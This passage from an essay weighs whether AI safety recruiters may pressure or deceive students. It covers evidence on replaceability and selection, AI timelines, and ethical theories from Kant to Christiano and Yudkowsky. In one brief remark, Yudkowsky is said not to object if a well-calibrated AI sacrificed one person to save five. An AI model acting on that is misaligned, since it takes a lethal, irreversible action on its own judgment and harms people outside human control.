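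The calculation changes if the person on the waiting list finds another job in AI safety. They may then displace someone else, who may displace a third person. The chain ends when someone either gives up on the field or takes a job that would have stayed empty, and the field gains a whole extra worker only in the second case.

The gap of 5 units is invented, but some evidence suggests that the expected gap is small. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors later rated them. The 126th and 127th candidates may differ a great deal in ability, but nobody can tell in advance which is better.

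Larger numbers of applicants therefore help less than one might expect. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and applications explain a quarter of the variation in it. If twice as many similar people applied for the same 126 places, the average successful applicant would improve by about 0.14 standard deviations, or 2 points on a scale like that of IQ. Even with perfect selection, the improvement would be only about 4 points. (MATS could measure ratings only for people it had admitted, so the truth for the whole pool probably lies somewhere in between.)

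Recruiting could still help if it brought in people who are much better than the existing applicants. On the earlier arithmetic, one such recruit can be worth many ordinary ones, and MATS concluded that the quality of its fellows depends more on who applies than on how it chooses among them. But the organiser has to recognise such a person from a few conversations, and even mentors with a full application predict performance badly.

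Someone who fills a job that would otherwise stay empty can also be worth far more than an average worker. If an organisation can't grow until it finds a head of operations, whoever takes the job makes several others possible. The earlier calculation assumed that a marginal recruit contributes a tenth as much as the average member of the field. That may be too high for a student admitted just ahead of those on the waiting list, but it is much too low for the head of operations.

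The same reasoning has led some people to want more founders. *AI safety undervalues founders*, written by the founder of an AI safety organisation who admits the conflict of interest, argues that the field gives researchers too much status and founders too little, and that this limits how fast it can grow. It also predicts that growth would do more good overall even if the average researcher became less able. This prediction is plausible if new organisations bring their own supervisors, but not if they compete for the few the field already has. One commenter replied that the central examples of AI safety founders are surely those who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Anyone who thinks those companies have made the world more dangerous should hesitate before calling for more founders of any kind.

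### Training time and the date of powerful AI

A second-year student will probably graduate in 2028 or 2029 and then need a fellowship and a first job before doing much independent research. In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the median estimates were a 25 per cent chance by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033 that AI would be able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The survey came before most of this year's progress. The student will have four or five years of work before powerful AI if it arrives in 2033, but only a year or two if it arrives in 2030. Nearly all of that shorter period would be spent learning, and a doctorate would leave no time for work.

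Experienced people can be useful much sooner. Several of the leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed thought that, outside technical research, someone with one to three years of relevant experience might need only a short course or a fellowship. BlueDot Impact's course takes 30 hours. In November 2026 Anthropic was taking applications for a residency of six weeks to six months, aimed at professors, founders and senior engineers, with no background in machine learning required. It pays an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists other recently added programs for senior security professionals and for technical people who want to move into policy.

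AI systems that do part of the research make the student's position harder. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report based on 31 interviews, distinguished "Iterators", who run experiments within an established line of research, from "Connectors", who create new lines, and "Amplifiers", who manage and communicate. The large AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators. By late 2025 MATS found that employers still preferred Iterators but expected AI to take over much of their work. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, and employers foresaw less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. They also reported that senior engineers got more out of AI tools, because juniors often accepted code without noticing that it was badly designed. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its residency, saying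 that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most.

An organiser who presses a student to become a junior researcher may be steering them towards a job that AI will do by the time they are ready for it. There are two decent replies. First, if AI does more of the routine work, a person with unusually good judgement can direct much more of it, so the few recruits with that judgement become more valuable. Second, senior researchers have to start as juniors, so a field that stopped training people would run out of supervisors if powerful AI came late. But the second reply only justifies training a steady number of juniors, which the fellowships already do.

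Employers' forecasts may be wrong. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the MATS interviews' author said that nobody had formally checked but that the broad categories still seemed sound.

### Where many more people could help

The strongest case for a much larger field is political. The leaders in the February survey favoured advocacy, policy and governance, and efforts to influence companies when asked which areas most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14 options. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. An opposing political funding network, backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than 75 million dollars. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy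 group Humans First, argued that Congress will legislate on AI regardless and that organised constituencies will shape the result.

Replaceability hardly matters here, because a protester or a voter who writes to a senator doesn't take anyone else's place. Such people also need little training and no senior mentor. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He fears that it would focus on data centres and child safety, which attract crowds, and drop the risk of extinction. He also fears that a clumsy campaign would damage the credibility of the field's experts. McCoy's side has the stronger argument if legislation is coming anyway, but the worry about losing the main issue is fair, because extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll.

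Even if McCoy is right, the case for a mass movement does little to justify pressuring particular students. A movement needs many people from different walks of life, and spending weeks of personal attention on one gifted mathematician is a very slow way to recruit them. Transformer's sources want parents, workers and local volunteers who can talk to their own communities.

Recruiters also have to decide whether to send people to the companies that build the most powerful AI. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff at these companies who prioritise safety to leave. Yet some safety work is possible only inside a company, such as changing how a commercial model behaves without making it worse at other tasks. According to MATS, the companies fill such posts largely from their existing engineers. About 18 per cent of the advertisements in Zurek's analysis came from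 AI companies, so anyone who agrees with Bengio should subtract those from the demand for recruits. If many of the companies' safety staff left, some could become the senior researchers whom the non-profits can't find.

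## Moral limits on persuasion and whether high stakes lift them

Suppose an organiser finds someone the field badly needs and could recruit that person by lying. An organiser who counts only expected lives saved has almost no reason not to lie. Yet most people would say the organiser had wronged the recruit, and many would still say so if the recruit went on to a happy and useful career. This objection does not depend on results, so a better estimate of the results cannot answer it.

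### A decision that belongs to the student

The best-known version comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that people must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because people often use one another without doing anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that waiters use customers to earn tips and customers use waiters to get a meal, and neither has a complaint. An organiser who hopes a gifted mathematics student will work on AI safety is using the student in the same harmless way.

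Kant's example of wrongful persuasion is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. The lender cannot agree to this scheme, because it works only if the lender doesn't know about it. Christine Korsgaard, a modern Kantian, asks whether the borrower's behaviour prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to the borrower's aim. A false deadline fails this test because the student cannot decide whether to be rushed. It fails even if the student also wants to prevent a catastrophe. Similarly, a borrower who plans to spend the money on curing cancer may share that hope with the lender, but the lender still agreed to a loan, not a gift.

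Korsgaard's test is too broad, though. Imagine lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask the way. They have kept him from choosing whether to help, but it would be odd to say that they have seriously wronged him. The test could be limited to cases where the person has a right to make the choice. That right is easy to find in recruiting, because a recruiter wants a person's labour and talents, usually for years. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), an influential group of them believes that people have a right not to have others use their bodies, labour or talents without their consent.

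Modern writers more often put the point in terms of autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life by their own judgement. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that autonomy requires adequate options, the mental abilities to choose among them, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. Manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options in place but, in Raz's phrase, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The student who was given a false deadline can still go into medical statistics, but the organiser has tampered with the reasoning that should decide the matter.

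Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much of what is wrong with manipulation. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that a sensible person would not want a life free of manipulation, since it is so common in courtship. That seems right about a little flattery at a recruiting stall. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people with false information are less able to achieve the aims they have chosen. The choice of a career affects more of those aims than almost any other decision. Claudia Mills describes the wrong without relying on autonomy. She writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person.

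The organiser may sincerely believe that the student would be happier in AI safety, but Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating people for their own good still imposes an aim on them. If the student thanked the organiser five years later, that would not settle much. By then most of the student's friends and opinions might come from the field, and the same person might have been equally glad of a career in medical statistics after five years in it. The organiser's case is also weaker than that of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that ends up widening her options, because a class lasts a term and the organiser wants a decision that will close off other careers.

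The student is about 19 or 20, old enough to vote and to choose a career without anyone's permission. Age is no reason to keep frightening arguments from the student, and doing so would itself be disrespectful. But age still matters, because the student has never held a research job and has little to compare the organiser's account with. The organiser has heard the objections to a 10 per cent estimate and knows which ones are good, while the student may not know they exist. The organiser may also decide who gets a free place on a retreat. An organiser two years older than the student has less authority than the doctor whose patient took a drug to avoid upsetting him, but the student may want the organiser's good opinion just as much.

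Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. That would explain why it is worse for someone who has offered "careers advice" to leave out an objection than for someone handing out leaflets for a cause.

### Williams's chemist

Bernard Williams raises a different objection to utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons, and the older chemist replies that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will advance the research faster.

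Utilitarianism implies that George should take the job, and Williams thinks that is the wrong answer. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about, and his actions flow from it, so it is more than a preference for him to weigh against everyone else's. Williams says it is "absurd to demand of such a man" that he step aside from it whenever the utilitarian calculation goes against it. He calls the demand an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and deepest convictions rather than honest dealing.

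Suppose the mathematics student chose medical statistics after a brother died of an untreatable disease. An honest organiser lays out all the facts, including the best objections, and then insists that the student must give up the plan because of the numbers. The organiser has hidden nothing, so the student has no complaint under Kant's rule against using people. Williams's objection still applies, because the organiser is treating the student's commitment as a low-scoring entry in a calculation. There are also cases where only Kant's rule is broken. If the student already cared most about AI safety and was only hesitating over the form, a false deadline would violate that rule but would not override the student's convictions.

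A recruiter might call the student's reluctance self-indulgent when so many lives are at stake. Williams considers a similar charge, that refusing to do something distasteful for a good result is mere squeamishness, and argues that it adds no new consideration. In his view, someone who makes this charge is only urging people to treat their moral feelings as unpleasant experiences of little weight, and people will do so only if they already see things as a utilitarian does.

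George's dilemma has a close counterpart in AI. A student may think that no company should be building superhuman AI, while a recruiter urges the student to join one because someone less careful will otherwise get the job. The recruiter may be right about the consequences, but is asking the student to do work the student objects to, as the older chemist asked of George.

Williams accepted that commitments can be outweighed. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and offers to free nineteen if Jim, a passing botanist, will kill one himself. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) notes that a utilitarian can also reply that people should ask whether their commitments are worth having. Rajczi (2009), in *Consequentialism, Integrity, and Ordinary Morality*, argues that even if morality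 must make room for people's own projects, it doesn't give them a broad permission to ignore the good of others and do as they choose. The argument from integrity therefore protects a student with a vocation more than one who would join whichever firm made the first offer.

Rajczi also mentions Samuel Scheffler's view that considerations of integrity can justify permissions but not constraints. If Scheffler is right, Williams's argument permits the student to refuse but doesn't forbid the organiser to lie. Only something like Kant's objection forbids the lie. A recruiter may still ask someone to reorganise their life around a cause, but Williams's argument rules out demanding it as if only one answer were respectable.

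### Where constraints give way

Kant was an absolutist who endorsed the motto "do justice though the world perish", so on his view high stakes would not excuse a wrong. Few philosophers now think that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb, and seems to act rightly. Marcia Baron holds roughly that there is a presumption against manipulation, but that some contexts remove it, such as misdirection in a game. In other contexts, she thinks manipulation is wrong but other considerations can outweigh the wrong, for example when nothing less wrongful would prevent some great harm. The interrogation differs from recruiting, however, because the terrorist is the source of the danger and a student being recruited has endangered nobody.

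Threshold deontologists extend the idea to innocent people. They hold that moral constraints apply until the harm to be prevented passes some very high level, after which consequences decide what is right. Their strongest example is a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless someone tortures one innocent person. Many people think a morality that forbids the torture is fanatical. In a simple version of the view, the threshold is the same for every constraint, while in a sliding-scale version it rises with the seriousness of the wrong. The sliding scale is more useful to a recruiter, because if a thousand lives could justify torturing someone, presumably far fewer could justify a lie about a deadline.

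Critics say that any threshold is arbitrary, because there is no reason to set it at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Larry Alexander imagines that the threshold is a thousand and that 999 people are in danger. Killing an innocent person to save them is forbidden. But if someone pulls one more person into danger, the killing becomes permissible and saves all thousand, so the rule seems to reward endangering people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further difficulties. It is unclear how people should reason once they are past the threshold, and the sliding scale may be only consequentialism with extra weight on one's own wrongdoing.

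The objection that the threshold is arbitrary is the weakest of these. A vague threshold can still leave clear cases on either side, just as there are clearly children and adults even though nobody changes suddenly on turning eighteen.

Alexander's puzzle points to a worse problem for recruiters, who would judge for themselves whether the danger was great enough. If manipulation became permissible at a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, an organiser who put the chance at 9 per cent would have a motive to raise that estimate, and could easily justify doing so because expert estimates vary widely.

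A similar threshold might limit the freedom that Williams defends. The student would then be obliged to give up medicine if the danger were terrible enough and giving up medicine could help reduce it.

### Supreme emergency and conscription

Michael Walzer, a political theorist, gave the best-known account of such a threshold in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Early in the Second World War, Britain bombed German cities, deliberately killing civilians, whom the rules of war protect. Walzer hesitantly concluded that this was justified while a Nazi victory seemed close. He called the situation a "supreme emergency", which requires a danger that is both imminent and extraordinarily terrible. Most of the bombing came later, when Britain no longer faced defeat, and he condemned that later bombing.

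Walzer's defenders stress how narrow the exemption is. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, summarises it as covering only attacks that are "genuinely necessary" to avoid a morally disastrous defeat. Benbaji, in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, quotes Walzer's requirement that leaders break the rule only after "holding out for a long time". Benbaji also observes that, on this argument, the bombers violate their victims' rights even if the emergency justifies the bombing.

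Human extinction is at least as terrible as the defeat Walzer had in mind, but it is much less clearly imminent. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is alarming, but the danger it describes is well short of that facing an army about to lose a war. But an AI catastrophe might give no clear warning, and by the time it was nearly certain it might be too late to prevent, so a strict requirement of imminence fits AI badly.

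Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether the exemption should be neutral, so that one's enemies could use it too. The recruiters' opponents could also claim an emergency over AI. An executive might expect permanent tyranny if a rival country builds the most powerful AI, and someone else might believe that each year's delay in medical AI will cause millions of deaths. If the exemption allowed manipulation, all of them could manipulate the same mathematics student toward different goals.

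*Wartime ethics is weird* (Michael Dickens, 2025) describes practices that people ordinarily accept in war. Soldiers receive medals for killing and can be tried in a special court run by the military, their employer, for refusing an order. Governments may also force citizens to fight, which Dickens regards as slavery. Conscription is the closest wartime parallel to high-intensity recruiting, since it takes people's labour for a cause they might have declined. Dickens, a utilitarian, thinks conscription could be right in principle, as murder could, but that both should be illegal because people too easily rationalise harm as serving the greater good.

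One commenter, Larks, denied that war suspends the ordinary moral rules, because people may kill in peacetime if they must to defend themselves or others, and may kill in war only if the war is just. Larks also quoted an argument by David Friedman that is more helpful to recruiters. Friedman thinks a person under attack from a gunman behind a hostage may shoot back, even though the hostage might die. On this view, self-defence can override the rights of innocent people, and might justify a draft in a war so dangerous that no wage would attract enough volunteers. AI safety is far from such a shortage, since its fellowships reject most applicants.

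Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, defended conscription as a solution to a coordination problem: nearly everyone wants an invader stopped but would prefer not to fight. Preventing an AI catastrophe poses the same problem, because each person would like others to do it. But Wagner's defence relies on laws that people can read in advance, regular votes and a fair sharing of the burden. Another reader objected that even then, most voters would not have to fight, so they may vote for too much conscription. When Dickens asked whether the same reasoning would have excused FTX for defrauding customers to fund global health, Wagner said no, partly because nobody had told the customers or given them a vote. A manipulative organiser is in the same position as FTX in Dickens's example, because the people being manipulated, unlike conscripts, don't know what is being done to them.

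### Necessity, proportionality and success

Just war theory and threshold deontology suggest similar conditions for breaking a serious rule. The act must be necessary, its harm must be in proportion to the good it does, and it must have a reasonable chance of success.

Manipulative recruiting has the most trouble meeting the necessity condition. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) describes deontologists who think constraints may yield "especially if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe". The organiser's lie would have to be the only way to avert the harm, not just the only way to recruit a particular student. MATS has a long queue of applicants, so it is hard to believe that anyone needs to trick people into applying. An organiser who lies before making an honest request, answering the student's doubts and waiting a few weeks has also not held out for long.

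Proportionality does not clearly rule out lying to recruit a student. Preventing extinction would pass any threshold, but one lie would reduce the risk only slightly. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a lie that made the student 5 percentage points more likely to join would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 40 million. That still amounts to 200 expected lives saved, and most people would tell a lie to save 200 lives.

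The comparison with an ordinary rescue is generous to the organiser, though. Someone who lies to a murderer about where the victims are hiding knows who is in danger and how the lie will save them. The 200 lives are an average over guesses, and the figure would fall to almost nothing if the field had little effect on the risk. The organiser's lie is also more serious than a lie to keep a husband's birthday party a surprise, because it is meant to redirect years of the student's work. Deontologists are still working out how constraints apply when outcomes are uncertain, so whether 200 expected lives count as 200 lives is an open question. Anyone who opposes manipulation would do better to argue that it is unnecessary.

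In war, the condition about success rules out killing people in a hopeless fight. Manipulating a recruit succeeds only if the recruit believes the lie, stays in the field after discovering it, and does work that helps. The student could discover that a deadline was false by checking the programme's website, and would then have reason to doubt everything else the organiser had said, including the 10 per cent. But the condition rules out too much if it is applied strictly to single acts. It would forbid a soldier from fighting in any war that one soldier is very unlikely to decide, which is nearly every war.

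### Many small acts

A defender of manipulation can use the soldier example to reply that we must judge the policy as a whole, not each lie separately. Suppose organisers everywhere manipulated promising students, and this brought in 400 people who would have turned down an honest invitation. On the same figures, those recruits would save an expected 1.6 million lives.

This answers the worry about success, since 400 recruits might well make a difference where one would not. It does less to answer the worry about proportionality. If manipulation raises each student's chance of joining by 5 percentage points, organisers would have to manipulate 8,000 students to gain 400 recruits. The expected benefit is still 200 lives for each student manipulated. Adding the acts together changes the verdict only if we total the benefits without also totalling the wrongs. If that were legitimate, an organiser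 whose lie did too little good to be permissible could make it permissible by persuading enough other people to lie as well. That is uncomfortably like pulling an extra person into danger in Alexander's puzzle.

The reply also makes it harder to show that manipulation is necessary, because a whole field has more alternatives than one organiser does. Funders could pay experienced people to retrain, or train the supervisors that the field lacks. Williams complained that praise and blame, as one utilitarian theory describes them, work only if people don't know their real nature. A policy of manipulation has the same defect. Organisers could hardly announce that they were going to manipulate students, whereas a state can announce conscription and still conscript people. The policy would also be hard to hide from 8,000 students, who would talk to one another.

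### Hard cases

**A frank but frightening estimate.** An organiser who believes that the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent may say so. Fear is a fitting response to a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, so an organiser who causes it by giving an honest figure isn't tricking anyone. Hiding the figure to keep the student calm would withhold important information. But the organiser should also say that the figure is a personal judgement and that informed people give much lower numbers. Wording also matters, because some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90 per cent survival rate" than one with a "10 per cent fatality rate", though the facts are identical. An organiser has to put one version first, but can easily give both.

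**An accurate emotional appeal.** Suppose the organiser asks the student to picture a younger sister who might not live to be thirty. This adds no information, but neither do graphic pictures of the harm smoking does, and those are not obviously manipulative. The political theorist Keith Dowding would exclude appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share, which rules out this appeal from an organiser who feels no fear but has learned that fear works. A sincere organiser can still mislead the student in a subtler way. Thinking about the sister helps the student grasp how bad a catastrophe would be, but not judge whether their research would make one less likely. If the student asks about that and the organiser goes back to the sister, the organiser is misdirecting the student, even if everything they say is true.

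The organiser knows several people who left the field burnt out but doesn't tell the student, who doesn't ask. Someone who offers careers advice takes on a duty to raise this, and the student can't ask about a problem that nobody has mentioned. The duty holds even though recruiters for other careers don't list every drawback and many deontologists judge an omission less harshly than a lie. The organiser's reason for keeping quiet matters most. Forgetting is a lapse, but keeping quiet because the truth might change the student's mind is manipulation. No emergency excuses that when the organiser could avoid it by mentioning the burnout in one sentence.

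Suppose a scientist's work would by itself lower the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, saving 8 million lives in expectation. She has refused every honest offer, time is short, and she will join only if the recruiter falsely tells her that her old supervisor already has. Kant would forbid the lie, but a threshold deontologist should allow it, and given these facts, allowing it is the better answer. The lie would still wrong her, and the recruiter would owe her the truth and an apology as soon as the danger allowed.

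Real recruiters can't be certain of the facts that a hypothetical case stipulates. Since even MATS struggles to predict who will do well, a recruiter who is sure that one person is worth 8 million lives is probably overconfident. She could also discover the lie the first time she called the supervisor. And if the recruiter knows that she would follow the supervisor, he can honestly ask the supervisor to join.

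## Consequentialist reasons to recruit honestly

An organiser who rejects Kant's rule may still have good reason not to lie to the mathematics student. Many consequentialists oppose manipulation because they expect it to do more harm than good, and they often call the opposite view "naive". According to EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism*, naive consequentialists think people should always try to perform whichever act has the best results, while sophisticated ones think people should have whatever motives lead them to act well in practice. A dislike of lying could be one of those motives. Some writers also use "naive" for anyone who overlooks indirect consequences, such as an organiser who counts the 200 lives a lie is expected to save but forgets that the student may find out.

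### Acting as if everyone knew

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a decision rule in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). Like any consequentialist, he imagines the results of each option and picks the one he likes best, but he pretends that choosing an option would cause everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it.

Suppose a friend has told him a secret, and he could do some good by passing it on. If she had known he would, she might never have told him. So he counts what would have been lost if she hadn't told him, even though she did, and this loss is usually larger than anything he would gain by passing the secret on.

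An organiser who applies the rule to a false deadline has to imagine that the student knew from the first conversation that this organiser invents deadlines. The false deadline would then fail to hurry the student, who would also doubt the real deadlines, the 10 per cent estimate and the careers advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the organiser advises 40 students a year and that honest advice makes each of them 2 percentage points more likely to join the field, which adds 0.8 recruits a year on average. A false deadline that adds 5 points for one student adds 0.05 recruits. Under the rule, the organiser imagines losing the 0.8 and not gaining the 0.05. In reality the students may never find out, but even without the rule, the lie loses more recruits than it gains on average if it has more than about a 6 per cent chance of losing the organiser a year's trust.

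A choice made today can't change what a student believed last week, but Christiano defends pretending that it does. He says people base their expectations of someone on past dealings with that person, dealings with similar people, reputation, reasoning about what the person would do, and attempts to read their character from how they talk. All of these are connected to how the person really behaves. If together they account for everything the student expects, Christiano thinks, then treating the choice as if it fixed those expectations gives roughly the same answer as tracing each influence separately.

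Some of these connections count only under Christiano's preferred theory of choice, updateless decision theory. On this theory, people should follow the policy that it would have been best to adopt before they learned the details of their situation. Under causal decision theory, only an act's effects matter. The usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert and is offered a ride to town in return for payment on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, but a driver who reads people well will leave behind anyone who reasons like that. A recruiter is in a similar position whenever a student decides how much to trust the recruiter before the recruiter decides whether to deserve that trust.

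Christiano will probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret. The rule can permit this because the lie would work even if everyone expected it. The questioner would still learn nothing, which is all Christiano wants. A recruiter's lie has to convince the student of something, so it fails if the student knows that the recruiter would tell it.

Literal truthfulness isn't enough either. Christiano thinks someone bound only by the letter of their word is hardly a more useful ally than someone with no scruples. An organiser who says nothing false but hides the best objection to the 10 per cent figure would fail his test, because a student who knew this would have trusted the organiser less.

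He had described the idea more abstractly in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013), as a theory that recommends whichever act would have the best results if the theory recommended it. If a theory were known for recommending betrayal, people would stop confiding in its followers.

### The price of a well-hidden lie

Most lies stay hidden, at least for a while, but Christiano argues that this protects the liar much less than people think. Suppose Bob behaves badly towards Alice, who has either a 50 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of finding out. Christiano expects her reaction on finding out to be about ten times as strong in the 5 per cent case. If Bob would lose 10 units of goodwill on discovery in the first case, he would lose 100 in the second, so his expected loss is 5 units in both.

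He gives three reasons for the stronger reaction. First, if Alice wants to deter Bob from a trick that gains him 1 unit, a penalty of 2 is enough when she catches him half the time, but she needs a penalty of 20 when she catches him one time in twenty. Second, she sees a tenth as many cases of the well-hidden behaviour, so each one she sees counts for nearly ten times as much. Someone who catches one lie in twenty should suspect that there were nineteen others. Third, people tend to think that cheating when nobody is likely to notice reveals more about a person's character.

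In the example of the 40 students, a lie with a 5 per cent chance of discovery slightly increases expected recruitment if discovery would make the students wary for one year, because the expected gain is 0.05 recruits and the expected loss is 0.04. If they would stay wary for two years, the expected loss exceeds the gain.

The stronger reaction is limited, though, because a student can do little worse than walk away. One who would do that over a clumsy lie can't react ten times as strongly to a clever one. Alice may also lose something by punishing Bob, which Christiano concedes would weaken the effect. A reader objected that observers seldom know how likely a culprit was to get away with it, and that anger doesn't follow the logic of deterrence. The reader is probably right about the exact multiple, but most people do resent a carefully concealed betrayal more than a careless one.

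The same reader complained that these arguments don't support the rule, because they are ordinary reasons for honesty to weigh case by case, whereas the rule is to act as if discovery were certain. Christiano answered that the right behaviour varies less from case to case than people expect, so a simple approximation works well. This makes the rule a sensible habit, but the detection example doesn't prove it correct.

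Another reader pointed out that people trust those who follow ordinary social norms, not those who follow some other code of honesty, however well designed. Friends promise to be there "no matter what", and anyone who listed the exceptions would seem strange. Christiano replied that such a promise is straightforward if the speaker means what the listener will understand by it. By that standard, an organiser can tell a student "you'd be great at this" as ordinary encouragement, unless the student will take it as an expert's assessment.

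Ben Hoffman (2017), in *Taking integrity literally*, raised a more serious problem: the rule gives too much power to other people's expectations. Someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis would not want the neighbours to know what kind of person they were. Christiano had replied that the neighbours would learn only that this person would behave subversively if they disagreed with the regime. Hoffman answered that even this was dangerous to reveal, because groups that demand conformity punish people for having principles at all. Similarly, in a student group that admires zeal, an organiser's friends might think less of anyone who let a gifted student go into medicine, so imagining that "everyone knows" could lead the organiser to apply more pressure. The rule works best when the organiser gives most weight to the opinion of the student being recruited.

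About six years after writing the essay, Christiano still broadly endorsed it but was less sure of everything related to it. He had once thought such a principle should be judged only by its results, and now suspected that some motivated reasoning and philosophical error had gone into making other moral intuitions fit that view. He had also grown more reluctant to retaliate against people who wronged him. On the other hand, he had become more sympathetic to the idea that a person's choices are evidence of what similar people choose elsewhere, which adds to the case for cooperating. He still tried simply to behave with integrity, and considered this conclusion unusually robust.

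### Whether people can trust their own exceptions

Christiano's rule assumes that people can work out the consequences reasonably well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superhuman AI, doubts that they can when they are considering breaking a moral rule. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argued that humans run on "corrupted hardware". Evolution gave people a tendency to believe that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use that power for themselves. The belief feels like a plain fact to the person who holds it, so the feeling that a forbidden act is justified is weak evidence that it is.

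A recruiter's feeling that manipulation is justified is weak evidence that it is, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a recruiter considers manipulating people on 1,000 occasions, and it would be for the best on only one of them. The recruiter feels justified on that occasion, but also on 5 per cent of the others, or about 50. The feeling is then right about once in 51 times. A recruiter who knows this will do better by following a flat rule against manipulation than by trusting the feeling. Yudkowsky regards such a rule as consequentialism "at one meta-level up", because people adopt it for the results of adopting it.

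This lets him answer thought experiments like the one about the scientist whose work would save 8 million lives. In the example, the recruiter knows the lie is necessary and will succeed, and a human can't be in that position. Yudkowsky admits that this looks like a dodge, since the world can force terrible choices on people. He also limits the argument to humans. He wouldn't object if a well-calibrated AI with no built-in tendency to be corrupted by power sacrificed one person to save five.

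Higher stakes make the problem worse. A recruiter who believes that everyone may die will more easily feel that a lie is warranted. If false alarms therefore rise from 5 to 20 per cent, and manipulation is the best course no more often than before, the feeling is right only about once in 200 times. The one justified lie would do more good than before, but the 200 mistaken ones would do more harm, because damage to the field matters more when more is at stake. On these assumptions, higher stakes increase the temptation to lie more than the justification for it. The justification could also grow if the danger made honest recruiting fail more often, but the recruiter would need evidence of that.

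The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell reaches a similar conclusion in *Astronomical cake*, a reply to fellow philosopher Seth Lazar, who had called it inconsistent to believe both that the future of humanity is at stake and that acting with integrity is really important. Chappell argues that people who want to protect the future depend on others' support, which integrity helps them keep. Higher stakes make it more important to choose the better act, but they don't make a disreputable act more likely to be the better one. If stealing to fund an ordinary charity does more harm than good, he assumes by default that stealing to prevent extinction does too.

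One of Chappell's readers suggested that such replies leave people uneasy because many feel they value integrity for its own sake. They find it suspicious when a theory that doesn't value integrity that way is said to match their judgment in every case they care about. The reader added that this doesn't show the theory is wrong about any particular case. Chappell answered that these people should be just as suspicious of themselves, because hardly anyone thinks a person should refuse to tell a single lie if it would save humanity's whole future. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle whether dishonest recruiting does more harm than good. Chappell's main example is the fraud at FTX, and a false deadline would do far less damage if it came out.

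Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he argued that unlawful violence against AI companies would not prevent extinction. If someone stopped one company, others would buy the same chips and carry on. Desperation doesn't make violence effective, just as killing puppies won't cure a child's cancer however certain the parents are of the diagnosis. This argument applies less well to dishonest recruiting. Stopping one company achieves almost nothing unless all of them stop, but one more safety researcher may help a little, so a lie that recruits someone could do some good.

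The main reply to Yudkowsky is that people are not always biased towards breaking rules. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* (2025) gives the example of a person who fears extinction from AI and has failed to get the public to listen. Someone makes a convincing case to them that the best way to slow AI down is to publish eye-catching articles about its water use and carbon emissions, even though the person considers these arguments misguided or misleading. Writing the articles would bring the person no power and would destroy their picture of themselves as truthful, so any bias they have is probably against writing them. Dismissing the idea as "naive consequentialism" would end the discussion without showing that the articles would do any harm.

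Yudkowsky's own reasoning allows for this. He imagined creatures that overestimate how much their self-interested acts harm others, and thought they would need the opposite rule, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. So it matters which way a recruiter is biased. An organiser who gains funding or admiration from each new recruit is probably biased towards lying. A shy organiser may be biased against even asking the student to apply, and may need more encouragement to make an honest request.

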